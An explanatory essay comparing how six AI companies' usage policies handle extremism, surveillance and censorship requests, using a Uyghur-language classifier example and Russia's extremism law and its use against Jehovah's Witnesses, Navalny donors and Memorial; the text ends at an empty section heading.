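# Telling Legitimate Counter-Extremism Work from Repression in AI Usage Policy

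## Why do counter-extremism analysts and persecutors ask for the same things?

Counter-extremism work is the research, content moderation, prevention and policing that governments, companies and scholars direct at extremist movements. Repression is the use of state power to punish or deter the peaceful exercise of rights, or to persecute a group for its identity or beliefs. Governments that repress their critics often call it counter-extremism. Both involve sorting through large amounts of text, so people doing either now ask AI systems for help. The companies that run those systems have to decide whom to serve, mainly through usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with their models.

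In a hypothetical example, a video platform's trust and safety team, which writes and enforces its rules on harmful content, asks an AI model to help build a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that finds extremist posts in Uyghur. A contractor to a state security service makes the same request. The example would work equally well with Russian posts.

The platform has good reason to ask. KabulNow's *UN Report Confirms Al-Qaeda, Uyghur Militants Active in Afghanistan Despite Taliban Denials* (2026) covers a UN monitoring report that says armed Uyghur organisations, including the Turkistan Islamic Party, move freely in Afghanistan. KabulNow's *UN Report Warns of Growing ISKP and Al-Qaida Threats in Afghanistan* (2025) reports that Islamic State's Afghan branch has tried to recruit through online propaganda in Russian, Dari, Pashto and Uzbek. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh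 report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) adds that terrorist groups have become more adept at using AI to radicalise and recruit, though the monitors do not see a step change in capability. The contractor could truthfully cite all of these facts too.

Analysts and persecutors could also use identical code. A developer collects posts, labels a few thousand of them by hand as extremist or not, and trains a multilingual language model further on those examples. The resulting program gives each new post a score between 0 and 1. Posts above some threshold go into a queue for a person to review, and the steps are the same whoever that person is.

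Published research shows that the wording of a request reveals little about its purpose. In *Detection of offensive content in the Kazakh language*, Bolatbek, Sagynay and colleagues (2025) trained standard classifiers to find "destructive content" in Kazakh, a category that included religious extremism and "nation oriented extremism" alongside racism and cyberbullying. Their stated concern is online safety, but their methods would suit an analyst and a persecutor equally. A mention of the police does little to distinguish the two either. More than half of the works reviewed in *A survey on extremism analysis using natural language processing* used classification, and helping law enforcement identify extremist content is one of the field's main aims. A usage policy that treated "for the police" as a warning sign would flag much of the legitimate research.

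Analysts and persecutors may differ first in what they label extremist. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) tested the effect of such labels by asking several language models which of 200,000 English documents from Dolma, an open collection of training text, were extremist, changing only the definition in the prompt. The model Gemma 4 flagged 301 documents using the scholar J. M. Berger's definition, which is based on hostility between an in-group and an out-group. It flagged 205 using the scholar Alex Schmid's, which lists traits such as intolerance and hostility to democracy. Only 155 documents appeared in both sets. The British government's definition gave results much closer to Schmid's, with 195 documents flagged and 154 in common, so a change of wording does not always matter. But all three definitions come from people who had liberal democracies in mind. A security service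 that counts prayer or criticism of a war as extremism would presumably get a very different set of flagged documents from the same model.

The requests also differ in their legal basis. A platform that removes recruitment videos for a group on the UN sanctions list has a basis that most states recognise. The contractor's client relies on its own laws' definition of extremism, which may cover people who have never advocated violence.

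Platforms and repressive officials also respond differently to a flag. On a platform, a moderator deletes a post or suspends an account, and the user may be able to appeal. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, officials have inspected people's phones at checkpoints and sent those they flagged for religious or political "transgressions" to "re-education centres". According to *Future Responses to Managing Muslim Ethnic Minorities in China*, there were no strict guidelines for deciding what counted, and local officials' misreadings led to many detentions. Classifiers also misread many texts. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, closely read thirty texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and another model had confirmed. She found extremist content in ten. Of the rest, four were news articles, and four were political discussions from outside Europe and North America that she could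 not judge without local context. Thirty texts is a small sample, but an error rate anywhere near that would do far more harm where police detain people because of a classifier's score than where a platform deletes their posts.

### Terrorism, violent extremism and extremism

Much of the trouble comes from the word "extremist", the loosest of three terms that officials often treat as interchangeable.

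Terrorism is serious violence, or the threat of it, intended to terrorise the public or coerce a government. States have never agreed on a single definition. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a body through which technology companies cooperate against terrorist content, has gathered 60 national definitions and four from intergovernmental bodies in GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism*. There is, however, a widely cited benchmark. It draws on Security Council Resolution 1566 of 2004 and on a model definition by the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, an independent expert who reports to the UN. ODIHR (2025), the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, urges states to follow it. Under the benchmark an act is terrorist only if it passes three tests together:

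- It is grave enough: hostage-taking, an act intended to kill or seriously injure, or an act involving lethal or serious physical violence.
- Its purpose is to provoke terror among the public or to compel a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it.
- It is already an offence under the international conventions on terrorism or, failing that, a serious crime in national law.

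Even the model definition is disputed in places. ODIHR wants states to leave mere threats out of the offence, because a threat without any act may not be serious enough and a loosely worded ban could punish speech. GICJ's *When fighting terror threatens human rights* describes a January 2026 report by Ben Saul, the current Special Rapporteur, that aims to update the definition.

Violent extremism is support for or use of violence to advance an ideology. The UN Security Council first used the phrase "countering violent extremism" in 2014, without defining it. Saul's predecessor as Special Rapporteur traced this history in the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights impact of policies and practices* (2020). She called the definition "opaque and deeply contested" and judged "violent extremism" significantly more hazardous for human rights than "terrorism" as a basis for new laws and programmes.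 GIFCT found only 18 countries that define violent extremism.

"Extremism" on its own is a label for views or conduct that somebody judges far outside the accepted order, whether or not they involve violence. The Special Rapporteur considered that the term "has no purchase in binding international legal standards" and that, as a category of crime, it cannot satisfy the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law forbids. ODIHR questions whether states should pass laws against "extremism" at all, because freedom of expression covers peaceful ideas that others find radical or shocking, and a ban encourages prosecutors to punish people for those ideas.

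None of these words has a legal meaning agreed worldwide, though terrorism comes closest because of the conventions on particular acts and the benchmark. For an AI company, this means that a request for terrorist content at least points towards violence, while a request for extremist content lets whoever writes the labels choose the target. Scholars and officials still disagree about what a sound definition of extremism would include.

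The shared vocabulary also helps persecutors. The Special Rapporteur told the UN Human Rights Council that states report their figures for terrorism and extremism prosecutions to international bodies as proof of their commitment, and earn credit for good practice even where the prosecutions violate rights. A contractor that writes in the language of counter-extremism may simply be copying the terms of its tender, without trying to disguise anything.

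### Where a usage policy takes effect

A usage policy can affect a request through the written rule, the model's refusal, account monitoring, and the contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published documents that touch on all four.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to promote violent extremism or terrorism, track people's online activities without consent, or identify content for a government to censor. It allows content moderation that doesn't serve any of these purposes. On paper, this allows the platform's classifier but not the contractor's. By itself, the rule works only on customers who read it and are honest about what they are building.

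A model that receives the request has much less information to go on. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should think and behave, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what people tell it about themselves. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. The answer then works as a policy, so if the platform and the contractor send the same sentence with no context, they get the same answer. Context can change that answer, and Anthropic counts surveilling or persecuting dissidents and journalists among the illegitimate uses of power that Claude should not assist. Anthropic also tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, because there are other safeguards, including separate software that blocks certain outputs as the model produces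 them. The company notes that running into such a block does not in itself mean a customer has broken the rules.

Account monitoring covers a user's conduct over a longer period. A single request for a classifier is ambiguous, but it is much less ambiguous when the same user goes on to ask for the names, relatives and home districts of the people behind the flagged posts. AI companies have published misuse cases that drew on this kind of evidence. Anthropic's enforcement staff may warn a customer, slow down or suspend the account, or close it. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total covers all kinds of violations, including use from unsupported countries, so it doesn't show how often anyone catches repression.

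Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the usage policy, so a customer who breaks the policy also breaks a contract. A contract can also relax the rules. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, to fit their public mission and legal powers, where it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A security service could in principle negotiate permission for work that the public policy forbids to everybody else. Whether that is alarming depends on how well the company judges the service, but negotiation at least gives it a chance, which a model answering one message doesn't have, to ask who the customer is and what will happen to the people the system flags.

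### Two ways to be wrong

A policy can err by helping a persecutor or by refusing people who work against violence. While their requests look alike, it cannot eliminate both errors, and reducing one will usually increase the other.

Anthropic's exercise with 1,000 users can be written as a formula. Suppose a share *p* of the people who send a given request are persecutors, helping one of them adds harm *H*, and helping a legitimate user adds benefit *B*. Helping everyone then does more good than refusing everyone if *p* × *H* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If the harm is fifty times the benefit, helping everyone does more good only when fewer than 1 in 51 senders, or about 2 per cent, are persecutors. Nobody knows the true share for a Uyghur classifier, and fifty is only an example, but the formula still shows what the decision depends on. *H* is only the harm that the help adds, so it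 may be small when a security service has engineers who would have built the system anyway, and large when a minor contractor doesn't know how to handle Uyghur text. *B* is also smaller if a legitimate platform can easily go to another supplier. The formula assumes that the company must treat everyone alike, but any way to tell the senders apart would help more than a better estimate of *p*.

The harm also falls on different people. When a policy lets a persecutor through, the people harmed are those the system flags. The Special Rapporteur found that religious groups, minorities and civil society suffer most from abusive measures against violent extremism. The people flagged are not the AI company's customers, have no account through which to complain, and may never learn that a model was involved.

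When a policy wrongly refuses a moderator or researcher, they lose time and end up with a worse tool. The refusal also affects users who go on seeing recruitment videos and, less directly, the targets of attacks, who in the case of Islamic State's Afghan branch have included journalists and Shia minorities, especially Hazaras. These harms illustrate why Anthropic instructs its model never to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. But refused customers know about the refusal and can protest or go elsewhere, so the company will tend to face more pressure over wrongful refusals than over helping persecutors, whichever error does more harm.

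An AI company can harm Uyghur speakers by helping the contractor or by refusing all work on Uyghur-language extremism. Helping exposes them to detention over a prayer or a joke, while refusing would leave them with worse moderation than English speakers get and leave recruiters free to target their children. The company cannot protect them by treating the language itself as suspicious.

A policy needs signals, which are observable features of a request, a customer or a system that are evidence of legitimate work or repression. Three signals reflect the differences between the platform and the contractor. The first is target definition, which states who or what the system should find. A definition based on violence favours legitimate work, while one based on belief, identity or dissent suggests repression. The second is legal context, the law under which the user will act on the results, including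 how that state's courts and police have applied it. The third is oversight, which is review by a body independent of the user that can stop, correct or remedy what the user has done.

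## What do AI companies' public rules say about extremism and repression?

Six leading AI companies, five American and one Chinese, forbid customers to use their models for terrorism. None of the six defines terrorism or extremism, and only Anthropic mentions government censorship by name. Their rules give almost no guidance on target definition, the first of the three signals. Whether they stop a persecutor depends mostly on clauses about surveillance, policing and privacy.

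Some of those clauses apply to an activity, such as tracking people without their consent, regardless of who does it or why. Others depend on the actor (a police force may need permission where a shop does not), the purpose (unmasking an anonymous writer to harass them), or the effect (harm to somebody's human rights). A reviewer, or the model itself, can often identify the activity from the request, but usually not the actor, purpose or effect. Rules that depend on those three are more targeted but harder to apply.

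### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document. Its section on violence forbids customers to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", or to give material support to organisations or individuals associated with any of these. Both bans are aimed at extremists, so neither stops a contractor who wants a classifier for Uyghur posts and describes the work as counter-extremism. Another clause in the same section might, because it forbids discriminatory practices based on ethnicity, religion and other protected attributes. A system that looked for Uyghurs as such, or treated prayer as a warning sign, would discriminate on those grounds.

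The section on surveillance is more directly relevant to repression. Anthropic forbids using its models to make or suggest criminal justice decisions, including whether to investigate someone. It also forbids tracking people without their consent through their online activities, communications or associations. That ban extends to previously collected data, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations. These rules apply regardless of who carries out the activity, so they cover a democratic police force with a warrant as much as a secret police force. A further rule bans building or improving tools designed for such surveillance, which extends the restrictions to a contractor who only writes code.

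The clause on unmasking people or compiling dossiers on them applies only where the customer intends to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Another clause depends on effect rather than intent, and bans uses in policing that impair people's liberty or their civil or human rights. Taken literally, this would rule out help with any arrest, because every arrest impairs somebody's liberty. Whoever applies the clause has to read in a word like "unjustifiably" and decide what counts as a justification.

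Under Anthropic's censorship clause, customers may not "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". The ban depends on what is done and who it is done for, whether or not the content is peaceful. It covers a ministry looking for jokes about the president, and also one looking for beheading videos if removing them counts as censorship, a term Anthropic does not define. "Specific" is unclear too. A list of posts to delete is certainly specific content, but a classifier that scores every post on a platform might not be.

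Anthropic then lists what the section does not prohibit:

- analysis or tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account
- aggregated or anonymised analysis
- content moderation
- authorised security research
- legal research and analysis by police and courts
- journalism

All the exemptions except the one for consent apply only "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above", so none of them settles a case by itself. A platform that uses Claude to sort its own users' posts is exempt, but not if it passes the results to a security service that tracks those users. Aggregated results can also be harmful. A monthly count of recruitment posts in Uyghur harms nobody, but the same count broken down by village might point to a handful of households.

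The list covers academic research only if it is aggregated or falls under another heading. A political scientist can count themes across a million posts, but one who follows forty named recruiters from site to site is tracking people's online activities and associations without their consent. A journalist doing the same thing could claim an exemption. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five AI providers as they stood in November 2025. They found that the terms vary widely in strictness and specificity and create particular complications for security researchers and computational social scientists.

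### Five other companies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" and do not mention extremism. Customers need OpenAI's review and approval before using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes. The rule covers purposes, so it applies to contractors as well as the agencies that hire them. OpenAI also bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, and predicting from profiling alone that somebody will commit a crime. A program that scores posts doesn't obviously classify people, but one that adds up each user's scores does. OpenAI has no clause on censorship and no exemption for moderation. Its broadest protection is a ban on using its services to interfere with people's exercise of human rights.

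Version 2.0 of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct dates from April 2025 and was still in use in 2026, according to the change log for Microsoft's product terms. It describes terrorist content in more detail than any of the other companies' rules. It bans content that depicts an act of terrorism, praises or supports a terrorist organisation or a violent terrorist ideology, or helps with recruitment, but it does not explain what makes an organisation terrorist. Because a ban on depicting attacks would also catch the material that moderators work with, the code allows customers to collect, generate and classify banned content to train and test safety systems for their own use. This exception clearly covers a platform training its own moderation system, but it fits a contractor building a system for someone else much less well.

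Microsoft also forbids classifying or filtering content in ways that can harm individuals or society. The rule covers its moderation tool, Azure AI Content Safety, including categories that customers create. A customer could build a working category for religious "transgressions", but doing so would breach the code.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism" and content that tracks or monitors people without their consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Research on propaganda easily fits these exceptions. A security ministry would no doubt claim public benefits too, but Google decides. Google's separate policy for cloud customers lists "terrorism or violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury"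 among illegal activities. If the phrase "that can cause death, serious harm, or injury" applies to terrorism as well as violence, this is the closest any of the companies comes to defining terrorism.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a model that people download and run on their own machines, where Meta can't monitor its use. It lists "violence or terrorism" as an example of illegal activity and contains no clause on censorship. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers and government agencies whose projects the policy forbids to submit a detailed request. Meta has since released an open model without such a policy. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the model on 10 August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no rules against terrorism, surveillance or censorship. The model's documentation, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*,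 strongly recommends, but does not require, that developers add their own guardrails.

The terms of DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese company, ban the promotion of violence or "terrorist/extremism content", without specifying violent extremism. They do not ban surveillance or censorship, but they require human review before customers use the model's output for decisions with a legal or material effect on people.

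The table sorts the main rules by what decides whether a customer has broken them.

| Company | Rule | Turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No promoting violent extremism or terrorism | Activity |
| | No tracking people without consent | Activity |
| | No finding content to censor for a government | Activity and actor |
| | No unmasking people in order to harass or surveil them | Purpose |
| | No police use that impairs human rights | Actor and effect |
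| OpenAI | No use for terrorism or violence | Purpose |
| | No police, security or intelligence work without approval | Purpose, then actor |
| | No interference with the exercise of human rights | Effect |
| Microsoft | No content that depicts or supports terrorism | Activity |
| | No classifying or filtering that can harm people | Effect |
| Google | No content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism | Effect |
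| | No tracking people without consent | Activity |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No illegal activity such as terrorism | Activity, as the law defines it |
| | No collecting private information without a legal right | Activity, as the law defines it |
| DeepSeek | No promoting violence or "terrorist/extremism content" | Activity |
| | No purposes that break laws or "regulatory policies" | Purpose, as the law defines it |

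The missing definitions also affect how models behave, because developers train their models to follow the policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers filter forbidden material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some kinds of content for GPT-4, and tune models to refuse certain requests. Meta named terrorism among the risks it wanted to reduce through tuning in Llama 2. If the written rule doesn't explain what counts as terrorism, the people who choose and label the training examples decide in practice, and customers never see what they decided.

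### How the wording changed

In June 2024 Anthropic banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", with exceptions for back-office work and the search for missing persons. The rule depended on who the customer was, so it was simple to apply to customers who identified themselves as police. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced clearer language from September 2025, because the exceptions had made it hard to tell what was permitted. The company said the update did not change what was allowed. Read literally, though, the 2024 wording barred a police force from using Claude to analyse burglary statistics, while the current exemption for aggregated analysis permits it. Either the 2024 text was stricter than the company's practice, or the update did change what was allowed.

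The censorship clause has stayed the same, word for word, since at least 2024. The exemption for moderation was added after the 2024 policy. The tracking clause used to cover a person's location, emotional state and communications. It now also covers online activities and associations, and it applies to data collected earlier, which would include an archive of data from seized phones.

Anthropic has also relaxed a rule that hindered counter-extremism work. In 2024 it banned content that would "depict support" for extremist organisations, which included invented propaganda that a moderator might request to train a classifier. It replaced that rule with a ban on material support, which is aimed at real help. Google made a similar change. An older version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* banned "promoting or generating violent extremism or terrorist content", and the current one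 bans content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presented the rewrite as a simplification with no new policies, but it also introduced the exceptions for academic and similar work.

In its early years, OpenAI reviewed applications before developers could launch them. According to its changelog, it dropped the waiting period in October 2022 and the registration requirement two weeks later, and relied on monitoring instead. It later returned to advance review in its *Usage policies*, requiring approval for "national security or intelligence purposes". The November 2026 version adds law enforcement. Police often handle extremism cases, so the addition closes a considerable gap.

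Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 lists "violence or terrorism" under illegal activity, as does the Llama 4 policy, and the wording hardly changed between the two. Meta made a larger change with Muse Glimmer, an open model it released with no such list.

### When a state dictates the moderation

Suppose a ministry orders the video platform from the opening example to remove every Uyghur post that "promotes extremism", and the platform uses Claude to find them. This is content moderation, which Anthropic exempts, but it is also a search for content that a government wants removed, which Anthropic forbids when done "on behalf of" that government. The policy doesn't explain when a private company that obeys an order is acting on the state's behalf.

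On a narrow reading, only an agent of the state, such as an agency or a hired contractor, acts on its behalf. A platform that obeys the law acts for itself, to avoid a fine or a ban. Under this reading, the ministry can get from the platform, without paying, the same work that Anthropic would refuse to do for the ministry's contractor.

A broad reading would treat any removal that a state demands as censorship on its behalf. Courts and regulators in democracies also order platforms to take down terrorist material, so under this reading the company would have to refuse to help a platform remove an Islamic State recruitment video on a judge's order.

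A better test would be whether the platform would have removed the posts under its own published rules. If so, the ministry's order adds little. If the platform removes them only because the ministry asked, it is acting as the ministry's censor for that task, and the legitimacy of the removal depends on whether the posts call for violence or merely express a belief. The moderation exemption therefore needs a definition of what may be targeted, which the policy doesn't contain.

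Even this test would miss some cases. A platform may rewrite its community rules to match what a government wants before it receives any order, so the criteria really are its own. An official may also phone the platform, leaving no written order to show. In both cases, the request that reaches the model looks like ordinary moderation.

Leaving the clause vague has some merit. Ministries could draft their orders to pass a precise test, while a vague clause lets the company's staff judge each case on its facts. That argument works for a reviewer who can ask the platform for the order, but it is much weaker for a model that sees one message and has to guess. Vagueness also does the most harm to honest moderators in repressive countries, who can't know in advance whether the company will treat them as censors.

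The other five companies have no censorship clause. OpenAI could object to the platform's work only as interference with human rights, because a platform obeying a removal order is probably not pursuing a "law enforcement purpose". Microsoft's ban on harmful filtering might apply. Google, Meta and DeepSeek have no rule on removal itself, although Google's ban on tracking would apply once the platform began to track the people who had posted.

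### When the local law is the abusive one

Anthropic forbids customers to violate any "applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". OpenAI's business contract forbids uses that break applicable laws, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to comply with them. Companies have good reasons for such clauses, which cause no trouble with fraud or drug sales. But the clauses can also make a state's definition of extremism part of a company's rules without anyone at the company agreeing to it. Suppose a state has banned a peaceful religious movement as extremist and made it a crime to share its literature. A member who asks Claude to translate a pamphlet breaks the law, and therefore the usage policy, though the pamphlet contains nothing violent.

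An abusive local law helps the persecutor more under some policies than others. Anthropic's prohibitions are cumulative, so its ban on tracking people without consent applies even to an officer whose search for members of the movement is lawful. Meta's rule on private information is weaker. It forbids collecting or inferring information about people's identity and other sensitive matters, unless the user has "obtained the right to do so in accordance with applicable law". If a statute gives the security service that right, the rule no longer restricts what the service collects or infers. The same law can therefore put the believer in breach of Meta's policy but not the officer.

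Anthropic defers to local law on one set of rules, its requirements for high-stakes uses such as determining someone's immigration or citizenship status. These uses require a human reviewer and notice that AI was involved, but customers must follow local law where it conflicts. If a state barred officials from telling applicants about the AI, for example, that law would override the notice requirement. The bans on surveillance and censorship have no such exception.

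DeepSeek's terms are the most severe example of the problem. They forbid uses that violate laws or "regulatory policies", and officials can usually change such policies without a legislature. DeepSeek reserves the right to review users' behaviour by technical means, including databases of the features of illegal content. If it suspects a crime, it keeps the records and reports to the authorities as the law provides. A user who asked about a banned religious text could lose their account and come to the attention of the police.

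The American companies can partly address this through discretion. Anthropic says only that it *may* act on a violation, so it can leave the translator of the pamphlet alone. This works well until a government official demands that the company close the believer's account. The official can then cite the company's policy, and the company has no text of its own to cite in reply.

OpenAI (2026) gave a different answer in a May letter to Amnesty International, writing that its ban on illegal activity includes war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, torture and mass domestic surveillance. On this reading, a government couldn't defend persecution by pointing to its own law, because "illegal" covers more than what local statutes forbid. But this reading appears in a letter, while the policy itself bans "illicit activities, goods, or services" without further explanation. The reading is also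 limited by international law, which requires crimes against humanity to form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Mass detention in Xinjiang could meet that standard, but the prosecution of one blogger for one post would not. And because the letter only adds to what counts as illegal, it doesn't help the believer with the pamphlet, who is still breaking a local law.

A company could protect the believer by limiting its clause to laws that are compatible with international human rights law, which protects peaceful belief and expression. Its staff would then have to judge foreign legislation, a job most companies would rather avoid. Microsoft has already taken on a similar job in its rule against inferring people's race, religion and other sensitive attributes without their consent. The rule excepts lawful use by officials who answer to courts in a country with "a fair and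 independent judiciary". No other rule from the six companies makes a permission depend on the quality of a country's courts, and so no other uses legal context and oversight as signals. The rule covers only one activity, and the code does not specify who decides which judiciaries qualify.

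## How did Russia's extremism law come to cover peaceful critics?

Russia has done what the state in the pamphlet example did. Its courts banned the Jehovah's Witnesses, a pacifist Christian denomination, as extremists, and believers still go to prison for continuing its activities. SOVA Center's *Утвержден приговор двум Свидетелям Иеговы из Адыгеи* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a higher court upheld the sentences of two Witnesses from the southern region of Adygea, one of whom had received four years in a penal colony. SOVA Center is a Russian research group that tracks hate crime and the misuse of extremism laws, and the Russian authorities have labelled it a "foreign agent".

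The ban is based on Federal Law 114-FZ of 2002, which prosecutors have since used against the country's best-known opposition movement, an American technology company and gay people, as well as neo-Nazis who planned a bombing.

### What the law counts as extremism

The Russian Federation's *On Countering Extremist Activities* (2002), in a translation that includes amendments up to October 2020, defines extremism as a list of acts. Some involve violence, such as forcibly changing the constitutional system or using violence or threats to obstruct an election. Others require none:

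- inciting "social, racial, national or religious strife"
- claiming that people are exceptional, superior or deficient because of their religion, ethnicity, language or social group
- displaying the symbols of a banned extremist organisation
- knowingly and publicly making a false accusation that a senior official committed extremist crimes in office
- funding or otherwise assisting any listed act, including by providing printing or telephone services

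As adopted in 2002, the Russian Federation's *On the Counteraction of Extremist Activity* covered social hatred only if it was "associated with violence or calls for violence". Parliamentary monitors at the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, say that condition was removed in 2006. But the clause on superiority, which matters most to religious groups, was in the law from the start and never required violence.

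The definition is also circular. An extremist organisation is one that a court has banned for extremism, and showing its symbols or sending it money then counts as extremism too. One court decision can therefore make it an offence to wear a badge or make a monthly donation.

The law provides for two public lists. To get a text onto the Federal List of Extremist Materials, a prosecutor asks a court in the area where it was found or distributed to declare it extremist. If the court agrees, the Justice Ministry has 30 days to add the text, and the ban applies nationwide. The list had 5,489 entries at the end of 2025, according to SOVA Center's *Counter-Extremism in 2025* (2026). The Bible, the Quran, the Tanakh and the Kangyur (a Buddhist canon) are exempt, but other religious texts are not.

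People affected by a ban may learn of it too late to object. In 2010, a court in Kemerovo banned six Jehovah's Witness publications based on one expert report, which found no calls to violence. Local believers discovered the ban when the publications appeared on the list. The court then refused to hear their appeal because they had not taken part in the original hearing.

The second list names banned organisations and had 129 entries at the end of 2025. A prosecutor may first send an organisation a written warning, and it can be dissolved if new signs of extremism appear within 12 months. A court can also dissolve an organisation directly if its extremist activity has caused harm or a real danger of harm. Under the Criminal Code as it stood in 2020, taking part in a banned organisation carried up to six years in prison, and organising its activities carried six to ten.

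### The warning in 2012

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reviewed the statute at the request of the Council's parliamentary assembly. Its *Opinion on the Federal Law on Combating Extremist Activity* (2012) criticised the basic definitions of extremism and of extremist actions, organisations and materials. The Commission wanted the clause on inciting strife to require violence expressly. It also warned that the clause on superiority could cover believers who argue that their own faith is the true one.

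According to the summary in the Venice Commission's *Russia*, the Commission accepted that fighting extremism was a legitimate aim. But it recommended that Russia bring all the law's definitions and instruments, including warnings, bans on organisations and the closure of media outlets, into line with the European Convention on Human Rights. Russian officials replied that guidance from their Supreme Court, expert interpretation and good faith would prevent abuse. The Commission did not think such assurances were enough.

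Later events supported the Commission's assessment. In October 2021 the Russian Supreme Court told judges that members of a banned group do not commit a crime merely by worshipping, together or alone, unless they are continuing the banned organisation. By SOVA's count, courts still convicted 126 Jehovah's Witnesses in 2024 and 124 in 2025, most of them for continuing their organisations' activities. The guidance changed little because judges could treat a prayer meeting as a continuation.

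### From believers to donors

SOVA Center's *Inappropriate Enforcement of Anti-Extremist Legislation in Russia in 2012* (2013) reports that most misuse of the law in its first decade affected religious and religious-political groups, with the first signs of a shift towards political and social activists.

The Jehovah's Witnesses case began in the southern city of Taganrog. In 2009 a regional court dissolved the local congregation's legal body and banned 34 publications. It objected that the texts proclaimed the Witnesses' religion superior. It also blamed the congregation for a member's death after she refused a blood transfusion, and for conscripts urging others not to serve. The Supreme Court upheld the decision that December. In 2017 it banned the denomination's national centre and 395 local bodies.

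In 2021 Russia designated Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, which investigated corruption among officials, as an extremist organisation, according to Russia.Post. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declared the foundation's American legal entity a terrorist organisation. Prosecutors have since concentrated on its donors, helped by a partial leak of donor data. SOVA counted four people convicted of financing the foundation in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 94 in 2025. Most received large fines, but 12 went to prison on that charge alone. Matching leaked payments to names takes little skill, and an AI model could do it at scale without processing any extremist text.

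In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Moscow court banned Facebook and Instagram as extremist. Their owner, Meta, had temporarily allowed users in some countries to call for violence against Russian soldiers. The ban had some connection with violence, but it has also led to court cases against people who displayed the Facebook and Instagram logos. SOVA Center's *Anti-Extremism Lawmaking in 2025* describes a law of April 2025 that forbids advertising on the platforms of listed organisations. An AI company that relied on Russia's list would have to treat two of the world's largest social networks as extremist.

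In late 2023 the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement", which does not exist as an organisation. Because it has no members or charter, prosecutors can decide who belongs to it. Of the six people convicted in 2025, one had only spoken publicly about his homosexuality, though others also faced charges of sexual violence or coercion. Prosecutors brought new cases against 19 people that year, including three employees of publishing houses. In July 2025 the court also banned an "International Satanism movement", which does not exist either.

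On 9 April 2026, a Russian court declared the rights group Memorial, which won a Nobel Peace Prize in 2022, an extremist movement. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) called the ruling a dramatic escalation against human rights work. Russia had already dissolved Memorial's legal entities in early 2022, and the "movement" named in the case does not formally exist, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia declares Nobel Prize-winning human rights group Memorial ‘extremist’* (2026). The court sat in secret and excluded Memorial's lawyer, so the group did not know what it was accused of, according to Memorial HRDC's *On the designation of “Memorial” as an extremist organisation* (2026). Reuters' *Russia brands Nobel-winning rights group Memorial an extremist movement* (2026) explains that anyone who donates to Memorial or shares its publications can now be prosecuted. The court said Memorial's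 work was anti-Russian, was directed against statehood and spread "destructive ideology", according to Nasha Niva's *Memorial declared an "extremist organization" in Russia* (2026). Neither "anti-Russian" nor "destructive ideology" appears in the statute's list of extremist acts.

### What the European Court found

The Taganrog congregation and other Witnesses took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia* (2022), the judges held that the definition of extremism was too broad for people to foresee what it covered, because it required no element of violence or hatred. They noted that almost every religion regards itself as the true one, and that none of the banned publications called for violence or insulted other believers. They also faulted the Russian courts for not protecting the Witnesses from an overly broad reading of the law.

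The judgment covered 1,444 worshippers and called for an end to prosecutions and the release of prisoners, according to The Moscow Times' *Europe's Top Rights Court Rules Against Russia's Jehovah's Witnesses Ban* (2022). Hours later, Russian lawmakers voted to end the Court's jurisdiction. The Court can still rule on events before 16 September 2022, but it no longer has jurisdiction over the courts that convict Witnesses today.

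The same reasoning has since helped people who are not religious activists. The European Court of Human Rights' *Kashapov and Others v. Russia* (2025) decided 31 applications together. One came from Alsu Garapova, who in 2011 had saved a link to a video criticising the ruling party. A court in Novosibirsk banned the video in 2013 without hearing the other side, and Garapova was then fined for spreading it. Another applicant, Aleksandr Byvshev, wrote a poem about Crimea. After a court banned the poem, officials put him on a list of suspected extremists, his bank accounts were frozen and he lost his teaching job. The judges also found a violation in the case of a man who was sentenced to two years in prison for posting "Death to Russian invaders. Hands off Ukraine". That post is much closer to a call for violence, but the judgment addresses it in only one line.

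### The changes of 2025

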